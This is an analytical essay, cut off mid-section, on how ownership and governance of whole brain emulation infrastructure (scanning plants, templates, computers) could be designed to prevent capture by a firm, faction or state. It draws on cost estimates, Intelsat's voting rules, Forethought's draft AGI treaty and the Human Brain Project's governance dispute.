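# Ownership and governance designs for keeping brain emulation infrastructure from capture

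## What an emulation project consists of and who could capture it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a human brain into software. Technicians would preserve a brain, record its structure in fine detail and use that record to build a computer model that behaves as the person would. Each running instance of the model is called an emulation. Nobody has emulated a human, and attempts to emulate worms and flies fall well short of a full emulation.

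Because an emulation is software, whoever operates it can pause, save and copy it. A party that controlled the scanners, the stored scans and the computers could staff a company or a ministry with copies of people it had picked, and switch off the ones it disliked. The question is how to own and govern these things so that no single party gains that power. Few writers have worked out an answer for emulation. Most of the available designs come from company law and the governance of biobanks, satellites, nuclear material and AI. Judging them takes some knowledge of what an emulation project physically consists of, since somebody can take control at each stage of the work.

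### From a brain to a running copy

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap from which most later work starts, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes. In the roadmap's notation, a system's state x changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model will track one exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest aiming instead for a model whose error is smaller than the brain's own noise.

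Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a language model trained on somebody's diary, if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, would probably make something up. A brain emulation would remember the event or report having no memory of it. Unlike the diary model, an emulation requires tissue from the person's body, so the question of who holds each part of an emulation project begins with that tissue.

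Current methods of scanning a brain destroy it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove it and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick for electron microscopy, or into larger blocks for expansion microscopy. They soak the larger blocks in a gel that swells until individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, are visible under a light microscope. No known method can scan a living brain at that resolution, so a person who wanted to become an emulation would have to be dead already or die in the process. The laboratory could make only one scan, meaning the stored record of that brain's structure, and could not try again if it lost a block or stained for the wrong proteins.

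Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain would produce about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of data, and a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least two thousand times as much. The best compression so far, 128-fold, would still leave about 16 exabytes for a human brain. Keeping even ten exabytes in commercial cloud storage would cost about $2.4 billion a year, so an owner would have a strong reason to delete the images once the model was finished. If the images were deleted, no outsider could check the model against the brain.

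Sandberg and Bostrom call the next stage translation. Software aligns the images, traces each neuron and finds the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then have to set parameters such as how strong each synapse is, how fast a cell recovers after firing, and how connections change with experience. Images show little of this, so researchers have to learn the rules that govern these parameters from living tissue. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The rules probably vary much less between people than the wiring does, so a laboratory that worked them out could apply them to scan after scan, and would own something that every other project needed.

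Translation also shrinks the data. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and describing each takes roughly 100 bits, so the full description comes to some two petabytes, a millionth of the size of the raw images. It can serve as a template, a scan or saved state from which an operator starts many copies. The raw images would fill a large data centre, but the template would fit on a hundred ordinary 20-terabyte drives, which a thief could carry away in the boot of a car.

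In the last stage, the host (the party that owns or operates the computers) loads the template, connects it to a simulated body and surroundings, and starts it. If the host starts the same template twice, there are two copies, each with the person's memories up to the moment of saving.

### What it would cost, and who could pay

All cost figures for human emulation are rough. By 2026 estimates, scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, one to two billion dollars in microscope components and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process tissue. Scanning it in three months would take about four times as much of each. These estimates assume that a tissue preparation good enough to resolve synapses will work with faster optics that so far cannot resolve them, which nobody has yet demonstrated. At the speed of the preparation and optics that work together today, a one-year scan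 would need about 900,000 microscopes.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who led the work on the 2025 survey, gives a much higher estimate. Extrapolating from the mouse at current prices for microscopes and storage, Schons puts the first human wiring map at about $100 billion and each one after it at tens of billions. The gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the cost is. A large technology company or a rich state could afford either amount, but a university department could not.

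The cost of running an emulation depends mostly on memory. Even if the software updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, it must keep the state of every synapse in fast memory. That takes between one and 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many weak synapses modellers can safely leave out, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. One Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. At the central estimate of 20,000 chips and two dollars per chip-hour, an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million for a year of continuous running. It could run at up to about five times human speed. Going much faster is hard because all the chips have to exchange results at every step of a tenth of a millisecond. Schons also estimates 20,000 chips, for the simplest kind of model neuron, but both estimates draw on the same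 survey data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Several features of these costs favour a few owners at first:

- The first scan pays for the plant. Schons expects later scans to cost a fraction of the first because the microscopes are already there, so a newcomer would have to spend first-scan money to compete with an established owner's later-scan prices.
- The rules for neurons are expensive to find and cheap to reuse.
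- Very few people know how to do the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to it. One of their co-authors, Philip Shiu, also built the best-known model of the fly brain and belongs to the team behind the most publicised demonstration of it.

Computing is less of a bottleneck than scanning, at least for one emulation. One forecast puts the world's computing stock at about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, enough for some 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. Many firms and governments could rent the roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents that a single emulation would need, but no scanning plant exists for them to rent.

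By the same arithmetic, a thousand copies would cost $350 billion a year, so nobody could command a large emulated workforce at present prices. The worry is that computing will become cheaper and whoever acquired the plants and templates during the expensive years will still have them. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, an emulation would cost $400 an hour. At five times human speed, that is $80 for an hour's worth of human work, well below the $200 or so that a senior professional costs today.

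### Where the technology stands in late 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up and public benefit corporation, showed a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and fed. The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the company presented the virtual fly as a complete fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a simulated body.

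Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team joined parts that other groups had published: a brain model built from publicly released wiring data, a model of the visual system, and a mechanical fly body in a physics simulator. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model computes a response, and every 15 milliseconds the software reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of these set direction, one sets forward speed, and others trigger cleaning and feeding. Controllers that the body's designers had already trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The team chose the link between neuron activity and movement partly by hand. Vision has little effect on what the fly does, and learning and hormonal changes are largely missing.

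Critics focused on the controllers. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes brain emulation and wants stricter standards for it, argues that the brain model triggers movements the body can already make. The foundation says that in such a set-up, output from a random generator or another animal's brain model could also produce what looks like fly behaviour. It argues that the model's neurons should fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular, and that an upload should carry the memories of one individual. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a similar test in 2008, which was to train an animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation still responds as trained.

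Eon Systems and Carboncopies largely agree on the facts. Eon concedes that its fly does not prove wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. They disagree over the word "upload", and Carboncopies has the better case. The dispute matters for governance because Zanichelli and colleagues find that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. Without such criteria, a company could falsely claim to have an emulation or falsely deny having one, and a regulator would have no agreed way to check.

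Little has changed since then. A newer wiring map of the male fly includes the nerve cord that carries signals to the body, and its release prompted many home-made demonstrations in which fly brains appeared to play video games. For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could trace did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One had learned a single song and made little use of what the fly saw. A wiring map records how many synapses join two neurons but omits the synapses' exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons and researchers have had its map since 1986, yet nobody has emulated it. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, takes this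 as evidence that wiring alone does not hold enough information.

Mammal emulations are much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. The McGovern Institute reports estimates that it will take another 10 to 15 years to map a whole mouse brain. Schons optimistically guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could be built for about $1 billion in the 2030s and a human one for tens of billions by the late 2040s, if an emulation of a much smaller brain succeeds first. He adds that the costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

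He also expects the first emulations to be generic, pieced together from many brains, without any one person's memories. That would complicate any design that relies on the consent of the person scanned, because no one contributor would be the original.

AI could shorten all this, though how much is uncertain. Schons doubts that gains in analysis will multiply across dozens of steps, many of which involve wet tissue and chemistry. Even if AI removed every delay except the physical ones, growing neurons for experiments, testing the method on a mouse and scanning a human would still take at least six months, and more likely over a year. *Whole brain emulation*, by 80,000 Hours, lists as an advantage of the technology that emulations of simple animals should come first and give society some warning. On Schons's dates, a working mouse emulation would give governments a decade or more to prepare.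 In the fast AI case, it could give them a few months, which is too little time to negotiate a treaty or set up a new institution.

### Capture by a firm, a faction or a state

Capture means that one party gains the power to decide alone which emulations run, for whom and under what rules. Even a rich company with most of the market has not captured emulation if somebody else can refuse it a template, or if the people it emulates can leave for another host. The captor can be a company, a small group inside a project or government, or a government acting as a whole.

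In one scenario of firm capture, a company builds the first scanning plant. Two hundred volunteers, most of them terminally ill, sign consent forms that allow research and related purposes. The company keeps the templates, the neuron model and the computers on one site. Five years later, new owners take over, close the research programme and hire out thousands of copies of the three most productive volunteers. Customers who object cannot switch to a competitor, because no other company has a plant. When the volunteers' families write to the company, it replies that the consent forms allow this.

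Faction capture could happen in a ministry that runs an emulation programme under a supervisory board. Six officials have the credentials to start copies. One weekend they start forty copies of one of their own group, leave these copies out of the log, and assign them to audit the log and guard the computers. The board still meets every month and approves reports that the copies have written, and the minister believes that the ministry is in control.

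State capture can happen without anyone breaking the law. For example, a government could declare an emergency, and its parliament could pass a law requiring every host to hand its templates to the interior ministry and run only the copies the ministry licenses. If the hosts comply on their lawyers' advice, the government then decides which people exist in software.

A remedy for one kind of capture can lead to another. Public ownership of the company's plant would end the first case but bring the third much closer. Tight secrecy protects templates from thieves and foreign governments, but the six officials also needed it.

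### Whether capturing emulations would matter

Some people who have estimated the cost of emulation conclude that it would hardly matter who captured it, because AI will do the same work better and for far less money. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run and works at one to five times human speed would cost $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of work done, which is 40 to 200 times what a senior professional costs. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model. These people also expect AI of at least human ability to come first, and see no reason for it to stop improving when emulation becomes possible. The brain did not evolve to do office work efficiently, and a faithful copy would be just as inefficient. Engineers might compress an emulation into a smaller network, but nobody knows whether the result would still act like the person over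 months or years. On this view, a party that wanted power would try to capture AI data centres rather than emulations.

This is a strong argument about labour, and 80,000 Hours accepts part of it, that emulations may be less intelligent than other AI. The one clear exception would be if governments halted the development of more capable AI. No such halt is in force, but if one held for years, emulations might become the most capable digital workers available.

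The reply is that emulation matters for more than labour. 80,000 Hours warns that emulated people, who would not age or die, could lock in a set of values for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government. The objection to this half of the reply is that advanced AI could enforce a regime's values for just as long, in which case emulation would add less to the danger. It would still add something, because a ruler could remain in office in person, surrounded by copies of people whose loyalty is already known.

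The other half concerns the emulations themselves. 80,000 Hours lists the creation of artificial sentience among the risks, and Catherine Liang, a researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, expects serious problems over consent, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds. Whether an emulation would feel anything is unsettled, and Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist in the same interviews, notes that there is still no agreed way to measure consciousness. But if emulations can suffer, an owner who answers to nobody could gravely wrong even a single one, whether or not its labour is profitable.

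The argument from AI therefore weakens the case for worrying about market share, but not the case for worrying about custody, meaning who holds the templates, who can run them unseen, and who can confine a person in a machine.

### Four questions for every design

Any proposal for owning or governing emulation has to answer four questions.

- Who can start a copy? Starting one takes a template, a working neuron model and a large computer. If three parties hold these separately, each of them can refuse. If one party holds all three, nobody can.
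- Who can stop one? An off switch protects the public from a hostile workforce, and it is also a threat to the life of the person on the other end. A regulator who receives the switch gains the same hold over emulated people that the owner had.
- Who can change the rules? It may be shareholders, a parliament, the members of a treaty or a court. A strict rule that a simple majority can repeal next year gives little protection to somebody who expects to exist for centuries.
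- What happens when one party defects? The answer depends on what that party can take with it. A host that walks out with only its computers has lost the means to run anybody. If it also has the neuron model and a template on a hundred drives, it can start again in another country, and the parties it left behind may never learn how many copies it is running.

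## An international authority that holds the technology jointly

Governments could answer all four questions by owning the technology together. A treaty organisation would hold the scanning plant, the neuron model, the templates and the computers. Its member states would vote on what to do with them, and each would promise not to build a rival. The design appeals mainly because it might prevent a race between states.

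### The case for a single project

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that an arms race rewards developers who give up safety for speed. Salamon calculates that a project four years ahead of its nearest rival, with emulations running at a thousand times human speed, would have 4,000 years of working time to prepare safety measures. At the more realistic ceiling of about five times human speed, it would have 20 years. That is still enough for a lot of research, but a project can use its lead this way only if no rival is about to overtake it. A project that includes every serious competitor has no such rival, so it can take its time.

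Sharing also saves money. If Schons is right that the first human wiring map will cost about $100 billion, three states working separately would spend about $300 billion to reach the same point, and each would have to work out the rules for neurons itself.

Membership gives weaker states a reason to cooperate, because members can see what the others are building and vote against it. States with no part in the project have a strong reason to spy on it or sabotage it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how this worked with satellites in the early 1960s. European governments considered threatening to build a rival to the American system, but realised that their technology was too far behind and bargained for access and votes instead.

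The authority would need a charter that lists its members, sets their voting rights and explains how its rules would be enforced. Shulman has proposed an enforcement method for emulation, but no membership list or voting rule. The research group Forethought has published a draft treaty that includes both, but it is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A charter for emulation could combine Shulman's enforcement method with the treaty's membership list and voting rule.

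### Inspection by joint teams of copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines two states that distrust each other. Each has staffed its government with copies of people it trusts. The copies on each side form what Shulman calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The two states want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither will sign unless it can check on the other, and an inspector who sees enough to catch a cheat may also see enough to plan an attack. Shulman's solution is to use inspectors who cannot take anything home:

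1. Each state supplies copies from its own clan, a word the economist Robin Hanson uses for all the copies descended from one scanned person. Every team is mixed, so each side has somebody on it.
2. The team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering. The program's source code is public, and all members of the team watch the same incoming sensor feeds.
3. The team observes and tests people for breaches of the treaty. Shulman has it cover every citizen in the world.
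4. Each inspector has a separate means of raising the alarm, so colleagues from the other side cannot silence it.
5. The team's messages are short and public. A long message could hide a code, but a short one leaves little room for it.
6. At regular intervals the operators return the inspectors to their saved states. The inspectors forget whatever they have seen, and only the published messages remain.

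The last step also protects the inspectors' loyalty, because no inspector runs long enough for anyone to win it over. Shulman thinks that more states could join until the arrangement amounted to a single world authority. The same method could staff an entire police force, with one copy to watch each resident. Shulman accepts that such a force could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

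Each emulation would cost an estimated $350 million a year, so a team of two would cost $700 million a year and a hundred teams $70 billion. That might be worth paying to inspect a few large data centres, but watching every citizen would be unaffordable unless computing became vastly cheaper. The design also requires both sides to have working emulations already, so it cannot provide oversight while states are building the first plants.

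### Who controls the inspectors' computers

Shulman does not specify who would own the machines that the inspectors run on. Publishing the source code lets anyone read the program, but it does not prove that a particular computer is running it.

Suppose states A and B have signed the agreement, and a joint team is inspecting a data centre in B. If the team runs on B's computers, B's engineers could feed it false pictures or copy its memory just before a reset. They could also start a second copy of A's inspector in private and question it indefinitely, resetting it whenever it refused to answer. If A supplies the computer, B must admit a sealed foreign machine to its most sensitive sites and trust that it contains no transmitter. If the machine stays in A, B's secrets must cross the border as live video, and the rule about short messages protects nothing. Moving the machine to a neutral country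 would give that country the same opportunities.

The least bad arrangement is probably a machine that both sides build and guard together, and that shuts down if anyone opens it. It would be only as secure as the hardware's defences against people with physical access to it.

The saved states raise a different problem. A can easily check that B has not altered its inspector. A publishes a fingerprint of the file, a short number that would almost certainly change if the file did, and both sides recompute it before each start. But B cannot learn from the fingerprint what the inspector intends to do. Shulman suggests establishing an emulation's loyalties through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. B would need A's inspector in its own laboratory to do that. Because the inspector belongs to the clan that staffs A's ministries and army, B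 could also use it to learn what frightens or persuades A's whole government, so A would surely refuse. A could send somebody from outside the ruling clan, but then it would have less reason to trust its own inspector.

Forgetting also has drawbacks. Inspectors who remember nothing cannot notice that a hall with 900 racks of chips in March has only 700 in June. They would have to record the figures in their public messages for later comparison, much as nuclear inspectors compare records of material between visits, and each figure would reveal a little about the site. Every reset also ends a stretch of somebody's life. Members of a superorganism would accept that by definition, but an ordinary volunteer might not.

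The idea could still strengthen a treaty between states that already had jointly guarded computers and agreed procedures. But setting those up would require an organisation with members, a budget and votes.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and ran a global satellite network from 1964 until its privatisation in 2001. The United States had the technology to build the network alone. According to Forethought, the country chose a joint system mainly because of the Cold War, as it wanted to win over developing countries and did not want the telephone company AT&T to own the system.

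The first set of rules appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British printing of the 1964 treaty. Each member's quota fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61 per cent, fifteen European states had 30.5 per cent between them, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent. Britain had the largest European quota at 8.4 per cent, followed by France and West Germany with 6.1 per cent each.

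Ordinary decisions required a majority of the votes cast. The United States could therefore win alone, as long as members with another 8.5 votes attended the meeting. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in all. If members could not agree within 60 days, the threshold on some of these matters fell to 69.5. The table shows what different groups could pass if all other members voted against them.

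| Members in favour | Votes | Ordinary matter | Listed matter (73.5 needed) | Some listed matters after 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
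| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

To block a listed matter, opponents needed more than 26.5 votes. Europe had enough if it stayed united. Britain, France and West Germany had only 20.6 between them, so they needed support from smaller states. After 60 days even a united Europe could lose on some matters, because the United States and the three non-European allies had exactly the 69.5 votes needed to pass them. The Americans had insisted on bringing those three allies into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. Nobody could pass anything against the United States, and a 17 per cent cap on the combined quotas of newcomers kept its share from ever falling below half.

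The American company Comsat signed for the United States and so cast its 61 per cent of the votes. The treaty gave Comsat further influence by making it the manager that built and operated the satellites. Members took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought, but they knew who would win if it came to a vote.

A permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in 1973 and gave much better protection against a dominant member. No governor on its board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. Blocking a decision therefore took at least four governors with more than a third of the votes between them, so even with 40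 per cent, the United States needed three others to join it.

Each member state of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has one vote in its council, although richer states pay more. A state that pays a fifth of the budget can be outvoted by several that together pay a twentieth. This prevents the largest payer from controlling the organisation, but a state that could build an emulation plant on its own would have little reason to join on those terms. In the 1960s the United States kept developing countries out of the Intelsat negotiations partly because it expected them to demand one vote each.

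Some of Intelsat's rules would work badly for emulation:

- Intelsat based its shares on use of the system. In an emulation authority, that would give the most votes to whichever state ran the most copies, and the state could then vote itself more.
- Budgets were among the fourteen matters that a minority could block. A satellite programme can wait for its money. Emulated people stop when nobody pays for their computers, so a group with 27 per cent of the votes could switch them off by refusing a budget.
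- A member could leave on three months' notice. Members had free use of inventions made under the joint contracts, though only for the joint system. A state leaving an emulation authority could take its knowledge of the neuron model with it, and a promise to use the model only inside the authority would be hard to enforce.

An emulation charter would need fixed shares, a reserve to fund existing emulations during any deadlock, and tight limits on who could see the complete neuron model.

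### A draft treaty for a joint AI project

In a 2025 report, Forethought recommends Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project, but takes no position on whether there should be one. It argues mainly that the model is feasible, because the United States kept control of most decisions, its allies gained real influence over the important ones, and the negotiations took only two years. They were that quick because there were few negotiators, who postponed the hardest questions to a second treaty.

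Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further and includes a draft treaty, which it describes as work in progress and probably wrong in its details. The treaty has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. Members need permission to train AI models above a set amount of computing. Non-members that respect the limit receive a share of the project's profits and access to its models, while those that break it lose all AI-related trade.

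The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that respect the limit, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so any four founders could block them.

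The rule requiring six founders could be all that prevents the United States from making decisions alone. Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, and the organisation counted only the remaining 77 per cent as votes, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, giving it a two-thirds majority by itself. Forethought includes the founder rule in its summary of the plan but leaves it out of the draft treaty text. Any version of the draft adapted for emulation should restore it.

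As well as requiring votes, Forethought would place half the computing outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding state access to switches that shut the data centres down. It would also encrypt the finished AI model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless six of them agreed. The same method would suit stored templates, but it would do less to protect a running copy, because the host's computers have to hold the working emulation in memory.

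The draft covers only computing, and an emulation treaty would also have to cover scanning. Scanning may be easier to limit, since a plant with thousands of specialised microscopes has few other uses.

### How three people came to run the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project shows that formal membership can matter little. The European Commission launched it in 2013 to build a computer simulation of the brain, with an estimated €1.19 billion over ten years and 113 partner organisations, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). Henry Markram of EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, coordinated the project.

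*Flagship Afterthoughts* (Frégnac, 2023) is a participant's account of what went wrong. The contract that Markram and EPFL signed with the Commission differed considerably from the winning proposal and put computing ahead of brain science. EPFL also had a possible conflict of interest, because it was already running Markram's Blue Brain Project with IBM. Then the three-man executive board that Markram coordinated removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of functions such as memory and decision-making, from the core of the project.

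On 7 July 2014, 154 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter of protest. More than 800 eventually signed, and they threatened a boycott. Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* reports that Markram called the critics a minority and the accusations of secrecy groundless. But he accepted advice from the project's own advisory boards that the research board should have an elected chair who does not also lead a subproject.

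The dispute continued, and in October 2014 the Human Brain Project's board of directors launched a mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany, according to the project's slides (Human Brain Project, 2015). *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Theil, 2015) reports that all but two of the mediation committee's 27 scientists agreed with the critics on nearly every point. The committee's central finding, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Brain Program Mired in Crisis*, was that Markram belonged to every body that made decisions, carried them out or managed the project, and also appointed members of the management team. On 26 February 2015, the directors voted to dissolve the three-man executive, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). The reforms that followed brought cognitive neuroscience back, set up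 independent oversight and required every group, including Markram's, to reapply for funding every two years.

The faction controlled a research budget, which is much less power than deciding which people exist in software. But because it held the posts through which every decision passed, much as Comsat had at Intelsat, it did not need to break any rule or win over a majority of the partners.

The critics won because they had some leverage. The project needed their work, and Theil notes that member states had committed very little of the $570 million they were expected to contribute. The leaders of an emulation project might be harder to dislodge. If the scientists threatened to leave, the executive could replace them with copies of those who stayed loyal. If the copies earned money, the executive might not need the member states' contributions either. The partners would have to keep control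 of something the executive could not copy, such as the computers or the keys to the templates.

The successor organisation, EBRAINS, offers neuroscientists shared data, brain atlases and computing. According to an EBRAINS chronology, six institutions, including EPFL, founded it in August 2019, and it took over from EPFL as coordinator of the Human Brain Project in March 2021. *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* describes it as a Belgian non-profit whose members are national groups of institutions.

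*Plans and Processes for the Governance of the Project* (Grasenick and Kämpfer, 2024) describes the rules for EBRAINS 2.0, the main European project of EBRAINS. Several of these rules would have prevented the trouble of 2014. Each partner has one representative in a general assembly, which takes the final decisions. A board of project leaders handles daily management and elects its own chair, who may not also chair the assembly. Outside advisers may not take money from the project, and members of the governing and advisory bodies declare their interests every year. But several of the project's leaders also sit on the management board of EBRAINS, so some of the people who run the project also help to oversee it.

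Opinions differ on how much has changed. Frégnac finds the same heavy administration in EBRAINS, run partly by the same people, and suspects that the groups with steady funding throughout the Human Brain Project were those closest to its leadership. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* summarises a strongly positive ten-year assessment, but the assessment praises the project's contribution to brain research, which a badly governed project could also make.

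### One authority is one prize

The main objection to a joint authority is that its success would make it worth capturing. If its members kept their promise not to build rivals, it would own the only scanning plant, all the templates and the only lawful hosts. Anyone who took it over would control all of these, and emulated people who wanted to leave would have nowhere to go. The captor could be a faction like the one that ran the Human Brain Project, or the state where the authority is based. The McMahon Act of 1946, by which the United States cut off its wartime allies from nuclear secrets, is a precedent for the second case.

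Forethought's 2026 proposal for an international project lists concentration and abuse of power, as well as slower innovation, among the disadvantages compared with regulated private companies. Forethought still tentatively prefers an international project, mainly because it thinks a project run by one country would be more likely to end in dictatorship.

The case for a joint authority is convincing when the alternative is a national monopoly, because eight partners with votes, switches and a share of the computers are a better check than none. It is weaker where several independent owners could survive, since anyone seeking control would have to defeat each of them. Because the first plant is so expensive, several owners are unlikely to survive in the early years but more likely to later, so the case for a single authority is strongest at the start.

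Supporters can also reply that the members could divide the technology physically by putting the plant, the templates and the computers in different countries. Forethought's shutdown switches are part of this approach, but they need more care with emulations than with AI models. If each of nine governments could use the switch alone, each could threaten the life of every emulated person. If six had to agree, a host country with three allies could block a shutdown. A switch that paused and saved emulations would be less dangerous, but only if someone outside the host country held the saved files and could restart the emulations.

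Dividing the technology among more countries also creates more places to steal it from. A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with many members could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this alone might rule the idea out. The risk is at least as great with emulation, because a template fits on a hundred ordinary drives. The theft of one template and a copy of the neuron model would restart the race the authority was meant to end.

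A third reply is that the founders could make the arrangement temporary. Forethought's draft would expire five years after AGI arrived or in 2045, whichever came first, and a new treaty would replace it. Intelsat's members replaced their first treaty in this way, about three years later than planned, and the United States gave up its majority. But all sides had expected the American technical lead to shrink, and the United States bargained accordingly. A state that hosted most of the world's emulations might expect its lead to grow, and would then have little reason to sign a second treaty on worse terms.

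Governments could also cooperate without owning anything jointly. Theil contrasts the Human Brain Project with the American BRAIN Initiative, which began at about the same time and met similar doubts. The BRAIN Initiative's organisers spent a year letting scientists define the programme in public workshops, then had many teams compete for grants, so there was no single project for one group to take over. APS's *Brain Researchers Announce Plan to Create International Brain Initiative* reports a looser agreement between national programmes to share data when possible and to work together on ethics. Arrangements like these leave no central project to capture, but each country keeps its own laboratories and remains free to race the others.

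## Open methods and many competing owners

Governments could also let emulation spread instead of founding a joint authority. Laboratories would publish their methods, and many firms and states would own plants and computers. No single owner could switch off everybody's copies or rewrite the rules for everybody, and an emulated person who disliked one host could look for another.

Whether this would work depends on how well owners can protect their computers and on whether competition between them would last.

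### The conditional case for openness

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the effect of openness depends on computer security. An emulation needs processor time to exist. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to that time, and that publishing the technology would then make it safer. They expect emulation to destabilise world politics if thieves can easily take processor time, and openness may then add to the danger.

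Suppose ten firms each own a tenth of the world's suitable computers and all use the same published software. If the computers are secure, a firm that wants more copies has to buy more machines, and the other nine can see this and respond. If they are insecure, the firm can run copies of a skilled hacker, break into a competitor's data centre and run more copies on its machines. Each theft makes the next one easier, so whoever attacks first has the advantage. Because the software is public, the attacker need not be one of the ten firms.

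Eckersley and Sandberg cautiously lean towards the view that owners can keep their computers secure, so they recommend open science and free software. Their recommendation depends on that judgement, which they made in 2014.

The recommendation is to publish methods and code, not scans. Open methods would remove one of an early leader's advantages, its private knowledge of how neurons behave, though a second laboratory would still need thousands of microscopes. A published scan would let anyone with enough computers run the person it came from. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects a few emulations to allow this but thinks most would fear torture, slavery and the exposure of their secrets.

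Carboncopies, which expects the early stages of emulation to be open source, argues that anyone planning large-scale violence would be easy to spot because they would use a great deal of electricity and buy suspicious amounts of hardware. The exception would be someone working inside one of the world's few giant data centres, which Carboncopies describes as constantly monitored. The chips for one emulation would draw about 14 megawatts before cooling, which supports the point about electricity. But most emulations would probably run in the giant data centres, and an owner's monitoring does not prevent misuse by that owner.

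*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection that would apply even if every computer were secure. It warns that partial emulations could give AI developers dangerous knowledge of how the brain works before anyone completes a human emulation. The post concedes that this knowledge may be harder to exploit than the post assumes, and that emulation research would add little danger if somebody else had already worked out the brain's algorithms. The objection also weakens as AI developers make progress without partial emulations.

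### Slow computers and early scans

Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, gives a way to see how much this matters. He generated 100,000 random futures, in each of which emulation arrives at

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

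The three dates are when a project can afford fast enough computers, when a scanner can record a whole human brain, and when neuroscientists know enough to turn the recording into a working model. Emulation becomes possible only on the latest of these dates. Sandberg then calculated how many emulations someone could run for a million dollars at that point.

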